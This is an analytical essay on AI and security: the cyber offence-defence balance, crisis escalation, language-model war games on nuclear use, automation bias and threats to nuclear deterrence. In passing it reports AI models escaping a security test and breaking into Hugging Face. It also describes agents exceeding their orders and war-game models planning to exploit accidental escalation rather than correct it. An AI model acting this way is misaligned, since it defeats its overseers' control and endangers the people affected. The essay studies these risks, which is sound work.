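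The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. The experiment supports hardening most strongly. Automated response is riskier because an agent able to cut off an intruder could also cut off a hospital ward, so an operator would want to limit what it may do without a person's approval. For equipment that nobody can patch, the most useful part of Anthropic's advice is its list of older, routine measures, which are safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and complete logs. These help even when a patch is late or never comes.

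### The short run

The pessimists' strongest evidence is the backlog of unpatched flaws. In November, almost 4,500 reported flaws in open-source software had no known patch, and many more had yet to be checked. These flaws stay secret only until someone else finds them, and other people are evidently doing so: VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in the ledger in September and about 1,670 in November. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rival to Mythos 5, also became public in November. Defenders may therefore have learned of more problems through the early-access programmes than they could fix before their lead ran out. Anthropic, whose business depends on these models, warns of new risks in an interim period when finding flaws is fast and patching them is slow. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also described the time left to prepare as shrinking.

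Optimists reply that an intruder who finds a flaw must still get in, stay unnoticed and do something harmful, and that defenders can stop him at any of these points even if they haven't patched the flaw. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports this argument from experienced practitioners. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, points to monitoring, tight permissions and the detection of unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, dismissed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He objected that the warning left out how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

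These experts were mostly answering fears about AI agents that escape their makers' control, and they spoke in September, before AISI published the Zero Energy results. Their argument applies best to organisations that already have good monitoring, and much less to a small hospital with old machines and nobody watching the logs at night. In the short run, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when the target is an organisation like that hospital, while large software companies that can patch their own code within days may already be safer than they were.

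### The long run

In the longer term, the better theoretical argument is that AI will help defenders more. Developers can use the best available model to find and fix flaws in a program before releasing it, leaving attackers to look for those it missed. Developers also have the source code, which attackers often lack. RUSI's commentary compares AI to hacking tools such as Metasploit, which caused similar alarm in the 2000s and became standard equipment for both sides. It expects AI to follow the same path, with the contest moving to whatever AI has not yet automated, such as insiders, specialised skills and attacks on physical machinery.

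*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* makes a more general version of the argument, comparing fears that the balance will be badly upset with predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. The analogy suggests that people spend more on defence once attacks do enough damage. But building defences takes time, and an attacker can strike before they are ready. Some optimists also cite the lack of a clear long-run trend in deaths from war. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure how easy it is to attack.

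The pessimists could be right about the long run even if only some systems remain unpatched. If programmers use AI to write much more software, new flaws may appear as fast as models can find them. Old equipment will also remain in use, and in the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better flaw-finding hurts its owners no matter how good it becomes. To avoid this, they would have to replace the equipment, isolate it from other networks or find a way to fix more than half of its known flaws. Replacement takes years or decades, while open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in months.

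Early access also makes defenders dependent on the companies that grant it. RUSI's commentary warns that a supplier's prices, its safety rules or its government's export controls could cut a country off, and that using an outside model on sensitive systems exposes those systems' code to the supplier. It recommends that Britain use the best foreign models for ordinary work and its own models for the most sensitive systems, even if its own are somewhat weaker.

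## Could AI make a crisis between states harder to control?

As long as attackers have an advantage over badly defended targets, governments will keep finding intruders in their networks, sometimes during a confrontation with another state. A crisis escalates when it becomes more dangerous, for example by moving from sanctions to air strikes. AI could cause escalation through cyber operations that a government misreads or cannot control, or through the advice AI models give officials. More than twenty years of cyber operations between states provide evidence about the first danger. The evidence on AI advice comes mostly from war games, in which players act out a conflict under set rules.

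### How an intrusion could make a crisis worse

Although spying and sabotage look much the same until the last step, the choice of target can reveal an intruder's purpose. In February 2024, US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had entered American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. They based this conclusion partly on the targets, which held little that a spy would want. The same reasoning doesn't work for a military command network, because both spies and saboteurs would want to enter it.

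Such discoveries would become more common if intrusions became easier to carry out. Suppose a rival has 10 hidden intrusions in sensitive networks, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered during a two-week crisis. The defenders then have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 50 intrusions, the chance is 64 per cent. Better AI defence would raise it further, because the defenders would notice more of the existing intrusions.

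Machine speed is a narrower problem, because a fast intrusion does not always need a fast response. An intrusion with Artex can take less than three hours and attribution can take weeks or longer, but a government that has lost personnel files can usually wait. The pressure to act quickly comes from attacks that could prevent a later response, such as those that disable air defences or military communications. Speed would also be a problem if states let their AI agents strike back automatically, since two such systems could attack each other several times before anyone had briefed a minister.

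Officials have suspected the wrong attacker during a crisis before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Attackers can also plant false evidence. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics used code resembling that of North Korean hackers, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

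Widely shared AI tools also leave investigators with fewer clues. Lee (2026), an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in the opinion article *Dark models* that an attacker's choice of model affects who can see them. Anthropic reported the 2025 campaign on its service, but according to Lee, the Chinese developers whose models hackers increasingly use do not report misuse, and nobody has publicly identified the model behind the attack on Taiwan.

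Hackers' companies, clients and rented servers also leave evidence for investigators, whichever AI model the hackers use. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a scanning platform and a relay service that a Chinese contractor group had built. It named the company behind them and listed China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces among the clients. But the group had been operating since May 2018, and an investigation that takes years would come too late for a president who has to decide within a week.

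An AI agent may also exceed its orders, as OpenAI's models did when they left a security test and broke into Hugging Face. An agent told only to map a rival's network might damage it or move into a third country's systems, and the victim would probably think this was deliberate. In 2017 the NotPetya program, which Western governments attributed to Russia's armed forces, caused a similar accident when it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Because an agent chooses its own steps instead of following fixed instructions as NotPetya did, its operators may be less able to predict what it will do, and a rival has less reason to believe them when they call the result a mistake.

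### Why past cyber operations rarely escalated

Governments responded to NotPetya with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges, and this restraint is typical. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states, and that conflict was limited in scale. Even physical damage has not led to war. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and hackers linked to Iran later disrupted the websites of American banks. A cyber operation can also replace a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

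This record is reassuring, but it does not rule out a small risk of war. If 100 incidents had passed without a war, the chance of war from each could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Few of the known incidents took place between nuclear powers that were already close to fighting. How far the record applies to AI-run operations depends on why governments held back.

Part of the reason is political, and AI does little to change it. People seem to regard a cyber attack as less serious than a bombing. In a survey experiment, Kreps and Schneider (2019), *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyber attack, even when they thought its effects comparable to those of other attacks. In Taiwan, where the government counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, Lee observed that people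 mentioned such figures without alarm. Governments can also choose milder responses, such as prosecutions, or ignore an attack the public doesn't know about.

The limited effects of past attacks also made restraint easier. The Ukrainian power cut of 2015 lasted only hours, and AI-run attacks have so far mostly stolen data. This explanation still holds, but it would fail if attackers could do in real factories and power stations what AI agents have done in Booz Allen's laboratory.

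AI most directly weakens the technical explanation. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) argued that governments cannot easily answer one cyber attack with a larger one, because access to a particular target takes a long time to prepare and the effect is hard to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardened simulated network in about 15 hours. Real networks have defenders and more ways for an attack to fail, but a government with such agents might be able to choose a target after a crisis begins and attack it within days. That would make retaliation and counter-retaliation practical, which they seldom were before.

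States will therefore probably continue to show restraint over espionage and minor disruption. Their past restraint is much weaker evidence of how they would act in a confrontation between nuclear powers, where AI could lead to more unexplained intrusions and let states respond to them faster.

### The first war games with language models

Governments may also ask AI models how to respond. The US Defense Department was testing five language models for military planning in 2023, according to a press report cited in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's experiment, a single model played eight invented countries, some content with the world order and others determined to change it. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace negotiations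 to a full nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences.

The researchers tested five models in three situations: one without an initial attack, one after an invasion and one after a cyber attack. They ran each combination ten times and did not tell the models that it was a simulation. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. No model de-escalated significantly over the two weeks in any situation. In the situation without an initial attack, GPT-3.5 became the most aggressive model, and its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. The researchers report this as an increase of 256 per cent, but the final score was 2.56 times the first, which is an increase of 156 per cent.

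Most of the models rarely launched nuclear attacks. In that same situation, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any situation. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched them in 7 per cent of its actions. When the game started with a cyber attack instead of no attack, average scores were lower for three models and higher for two. This lack of a consistent difference fits the human record, although it may only reflect how the game described the attack.

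Rivera and colleagues did not include human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In its scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the president, then advise him again after learning that an American AI-enabled weapon has misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

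Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this measure, the more capable models behaved less like people. Some of the differences were towards restraint. In the first round, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

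Teams of human experts that had de-escalated in the first round still had a 65 per cent chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models. The models differed more from the experts in how they reached their decisions. When Lamparth and colleagues had them write out a team's discussion, the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. Describing the whole team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the actions the models chose. This makes them poor substitutes for a real group of advisers, whose personalities and disagreements can decide the outcome.

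### Payne's nuclear crises

The models in those experiments are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Over 21 games and 329 turns, they played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then chose their actual move. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

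In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes rather than attacks on the enemy's cities. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear attacks |
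|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1, by choice |

(The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.)

The accidents came from a rule of the game. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only that model was told. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes list all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice in these games, so the results are easy to misreport. The rule also shows how an agent that exceeds its orders might worsen a crisis. Models sometimes planned to exploit the impression their accident had made instead of trying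 to correct it.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the game had a deadline. It was cautious and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but under a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them. A safety test limited to open-ended crises would have missed this. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole cause.

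### How much the rules and prompts decide

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more severe action, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost ground unless its opponent also conceded, and deaths did not affect who won. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the instructions mentioned the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, but added that all options must be considered.

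Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot have dictated the results. This is a good argument that the models have different tendencies, but it does not show that the models caused the high overall level of nuclear use, since rules that favour escalation could make all three use nuclear weapons more often.

Later experiments that did not reward nuclear use found far less of it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. The models advised real countries by choosing from fixed options, and gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per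 cent, depending on the model.

These figures and Payne's 95 per cent differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as differences in the rules and models, or each side reacting to the other in Payne's games.

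Small changes in wording can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt included a statement that the model's leaders expected it to win. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

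Users can also push a model towards restraint. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, they tested only one small model in one game, which is weak evidence for that conclusion, and they did not measure whether the more restrained countries still achieved their aims. Governments can also use such instructions to make a model more aggressive.

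Some models have shown little tendency to fight in simulated crises. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war but did carry out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers had expected more escalation, so they raised the stakes. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with human results in four simulated crises. The models' choices resembled people's at first and diverged in later rounds, but their explanations stressed stability and cooperation throughout.

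In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026), experts on nuclear policy and war gaming, object to using war games between AI models to study human crises at all. They argue that war games are useful because they show how people reason under pressure, whereas games between models show only how models behave. They suspect that models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and express their doubts in private meetings that no model has read about. This is plausible, but it does not explain why models trained on much the same literature behave so differently.

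Human war games also have limits, because an expert who plays a president for an afternoon will not face the consequences. The experiments with AI players are best read as tests of possible advisers. The important findings for that purpose are that models differ from one another and that their advice changes with the wording of the question. Neither finding depends on whether Payne's crises were realistic.

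### Trusting the machine's advice

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the person deciding could still simply accept a machine's recommendation. People often trust automated advice too readily and stop looking for evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the device that should have identified it as friendly was not working. A human made the decision to fire, but the soldiers had only about a minute and no independent way to check the classification. A British inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews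 to react quickly and trust the system. If the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the jet altered course.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew how the satellites worked and how they could fail, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz, who recount the incident in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, fear that an official could not question a modern AI system in this way, because nobody can reconstruct how it reached its conclusion. They go too far, however, when they write that Payne's games proved that AI systems ignore the nuclear taboo. The results of Jensen and colleagues contradict that claim.

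A language model creates a further problem because it can give fluent reasons for whatever it recommends. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could reinforce leaders' existing blind spots, speed up escalation and bury leaders in information. Touchent's results suggest one way AI could reinforce those blind spots. A leader who asks only how to win may get an answer that considers only winning, and may then take it as independent support for what they already wanted to do.

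War games could mislead officials in the same way. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that if a model recommends a pre-emptive strike in six simulations out of ten, planners may use that number in a real crisis, although it depends on invented rules. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of open-ended war games with language models. These models often control both what the players attempt and what happens as a result. Matlin argues that nobody should use these games to inform policy or crisis response without a documented safety case that others can check.

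None of these experiments gave a model's advice to real officials during a crisis and measured how often they followed it, so the size of the bias is unknown. It is easier to measure how unreliable the advice is. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent of cases (42 per cent for DeepSeek), the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. An official who asks once gets one confident recommendation, with no sign that the model might answer differently if asked again. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, if the crisis left time for it. But agreement would not make the advice safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

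## Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

In the crises described so far, both sides could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, which gave each a strong reason not to strike first. Some analysts think a large lead in AI could take away the weaker side's ability to retaliate.

One argument is that AI could weaken second-strike capability, on which deterrence depends. At present a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack because submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, missiles in flight are hard to shoot down, and command systems have many backups. AI could help an attacker overcome all three obstacles. A state far ahead in AI might therefore become able to disarm its rival in a counterforce strike, or the rival might fear that it could.

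Nearly all analysts accept the starting point, but they disagree about how much AI would help a country carry out a disarming strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make such a strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why they doubt this in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, is also sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. All of them take seriously the danger that fear of such a strike could create.

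### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the chance for each weapon is 90 per cent, ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

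The attacker would also have to know these probabilities. They would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a method works at least 99 per cent of the time. Nobody can run realistic trials of a strike on another country's whole arsenal, and Winter-Levy considers this a problem for every part of such a plan.

An attacker's chance of success depends more on the number of hiding places than on the number of warheads. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most weapons sit at known sites, and the only ones in unknown positions are on a handful of submarines at sea. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of five submarines would have a 59 per cent chance of destroying all five. A surprise attack in peacetime is therefore more likely to succeed than the figures for 100 hidden weapons suggest. But missing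 even one submarine could be disastrous, because Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The assumption of independence fails when a single fault can disable every weapon. Suppose an attack on the enemy's command system has a 30 per cent chance of preventing any retaliation. For an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 weapons, this would raise the chance of escaping retaliation from 1 in 38,000 to about 30 per cent. This is why nuclear command and control matters so much. Shared faults in the attacker's systems can also protect the defender. For example, a new kind of camouflage might fool the attacker's image-recognition software and hide every launcher.

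Some leaders might accept a strike that would not destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says most academic theorists see little point in destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal, since the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, a state that could not fully disarm a rival might still be able to make more believable threats against it.

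### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. The ocean distorts sound and is full of other noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. AI could pick faint signals out of the noise and combine sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite images of the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Pimpale imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones following any submarines the satellites find. He writes that some lasers can detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres, though only in clear weather.

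The most recent detailed study, however, Sanchez (2026), *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, only AI processing of passive sonar data improved detection, and only gradually. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, also expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them.

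Other researchers are less reassuring. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn that the task of hiding submarines from future sensors "may be insuperable". The researcher David Stupples predicts that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. Asia Times also describes Chinese claims of a system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two RUSI analysts treat these claims with caution because the system would need many layers of connected sensors. Even if it worked as claimed, at least one of eight submarines at sea would survive about a third of the time.

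Both sides can cite the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and at first had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Longer-range missiles later let the submarines patrol closer to home, but the navy could apparently still find most of them. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said the navy knew "exactly where they were". Pimpale thinks the United States can probably no longer track Russian and Chinese missile submarines with confidence. So a state can gain a temporary advantage at sea, and a large lead in AI might create another one.

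A state can protect its submarines by jamming sensors or using decoys that play recorded submarine noise. Russia and China can use the same underwater sensors to guard the home waters where their missile submarines usually patrol. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, underwater drones could also imitate submarines and change their signatures while moving. Searchers face harder practical limits, because small drones cannot operate for long or communicate far without revealing their position.

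### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to looking for them because the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. The country could also train its software on the many pictures of launchers in military parades. Better tracking would shrink the area an attacker had to bombard, and therefore the number of warheads it needed.

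Horowitz objects that a launcher may have moved by the time a weapon arrives. After half an hour, a truck carrying a launcher at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Doubling its speed would quadruple that area. Roads narrow the search. An attacker could also try to follow the truck continuously, but it would have to track every launcher this way and send each new position to the weapons in time.

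The defender has several cheap ways to respond. Lalwani mentions nets over roads, decoy vehicles and short moves at night or under cloud, although radar satellites can see through both. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. But he points out that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where they are easy targets. Dispersing them in a crisis protects them, but the other side may see it as preparation for an attack.

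### Shooting down the rest

Pimpale's scenario depends on the attacker intercepting missiles that survive its strike, so the attacker does not have to destroy every missile on the ground. If a strike destroys 90 per cent of the weapons and missile defence stops 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent get through, the same as if the strike alone had been 99 per cent effective.

Today's missile defences are far too weak to stop a retaliatory nuclear strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Firing four at each missile would stop it about 96 per cent of the time, but the interceptors would run out after 11 missiles, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 per cent. The retaliating state could also add decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a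 system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but could not block Russia's.

Pimpale expects AI to change this by making engineering cheap. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defence is bound to lose a spending race. In his example, AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts only a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s, which would make the two costs equal.

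Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold cost reduction is incomplete. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, most of the cost of producing and launching the rockets would also have to disappear. He replies that production also involves a lot of office work and that many parts are expensive because of the research behind them. Both points are true, but they do not establish how far total costs would fall.

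Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that predicts AI will speed up military research enormously, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 of them. At that rate, the roughly 100,000 space-based interceptors in Pimpale's longer essay could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer missiles of a faster type. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after a very successful first strike, but not an intact arsenal.

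Such a project would take years and be hard to hide, so a rival could respond by building more missiles or finding other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead.

### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

AI has already made more progress in cyber attack than in the other ways it could undermine deterrence, and cyber attack needs no new satellites or interceptors. Pimpale thinks the old software in nuclear command systems almost certainly has vulnerabilities. Operators keep many of these systems off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian computers that were also offline. Still, he thinks an attacker would be unlikely to take over a warning system, and could more plausibly delay or confuse the response. Winter-Levy likewise thinks a cyber attack might give the attacker time to find the remaining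 weapons.

An intruder would probably need lasting access to the network, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. The attacker also could not safely test its malware on the real system, so it would have to build a model to test on from what it knew of a very secret network.

Backups make a complete failure less likely. Lalwani says the American system has more than 150 parts, while the Modern War Institute says it has more than 250. Suppose a launch order can travel by four independent channels. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each channel would block all four about 66 per cent of the time. If the chance for each were 50 per cent, the attacker would block all four only about 6 per cent of the time. Channels that use the same software are not independent, because one flaw might disable several.

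Even blocking a launch order might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if the country's leaders are dead. According to Pimpale, Perimeter passes authority to officers in a bunker, who would still have to decide whether to launch, though people often describe it as fully automatic. A retired Soviet general said that planners had briefly considered a fully automatic system but thought the risk of accidental war too great.

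Winter-Levy and Lalwani gave their interview shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and months before the Astra models took over AISI's hardened network. These advances make cyberattacks a more worrying threat to deterrence than they were in March. But AISI's network had no human defenders, and the models started with access to it, so their success is weak evidence that they could take over isolated military systems with guards and backups.

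### Why the analysts disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether the obstacles to a disarming strike are physical or financial. Pimpale thinks each requirement can physically be met but has always been too expensive. This is reasonable for missile defence but less convincing for submarines, because Sanchez found that most of the proposed sensors would not help at all. Cheaper engineering would let a state build more sensors, but it would not make seawater more transparent.

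They also disagree about who would adapt faster. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead could prepare a disarming strike in two to five years, and expects a new class of submarine to take at least five years to build, even with very advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that defenders have many simpler options, such as decoys. They accept that their view might not hold if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months. A sudden improvement in analysing intelligence already collected would be especially dangerous because a rival could see new satellites and interceptors but might not notice better analysis.

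Analysts also disagree about how certain of success a leader would have to be to order a first strike. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI system's claim to have found every Chinese weapon. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when no other country had nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks missile defence would make an imperfect strike more acceptable. He also thinks accurate, low-yield weapons could cut the death toll of a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one. But fewer deaths in the target country would not make retaliation any less likely.

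Horowitz's article covers AI built for particular tasks and leaves out more general systems, so it partly answers a different question. He thinks tracking every submarine and launcher would require advances in batteries, miniaturisation and communications as well as AI. He accepts that the danger would grow if all of these advanced faster than most experts expect.

Pimpale's longer essay assumes that models will not complete tasks lasting several days until the early 2030s, which already looks too slow for software. But the essay names the production of sensors at scale as the biggest uncertainty in finding submarines, and faster programming does not remove that uncertainty. A disarming strike that a leader could trust to work therefore looks unlikely against Russia, China or the United States for some years.

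The deterrents of smaller nuclear powers are probably more vulnerable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that even a large American lead in AI would probably not be enough to undermine China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to strengthen its forces. It predicts that Russia, which has many weapons but little AI, would weaken over a longer period, and that states with small arsenals would be the easiest to disarm. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which is of little use if the state cannot develop or deploy advanced AI.

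### Fear without a disarming strike

A state may try to protect its weapons before it has proof that they are vulnerable. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that The New York Times found this fear among military researchers when it reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies. The studies are better evidence of researchers' concerns than of decisions by China's leaders.

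China has also been changing its nuclear forces. Pentagon estimates cited by Pimpale put its stockpile of warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and at 600 in 2025, with perhaps 1,000 by 2030. China has also invested heavily in the ability to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before incoming ones land. Fear of an American first strike was reportedly one motive. These changes began before the recent progress in AI, so AI is unlikely to have been the original cause, but it could add to the fear.

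More weapons would make China harder to disarm, but the United States might respond by building more of its own. Launching on warning protects missiles in silos but leaves less time to discover a mistake. In one American false alarm, which Pimpale dates to 1980, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He learned that the warning was false a minute before he planned to call President Carter. If a state's procedures carried a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be 26 per cent.

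Other precautions have similar drawbacks. A state that fears losing contact with its forces can let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons without further orders, which makes retaliation more certain but also makes unauthorised or mistaken use more likely. Winter-Levy notes that mobile launchers will have more accidents if they drive faster to avoid detection. A state that sends fewer radio messages to keep its submarines hidden may find it harder to correct a mistake.

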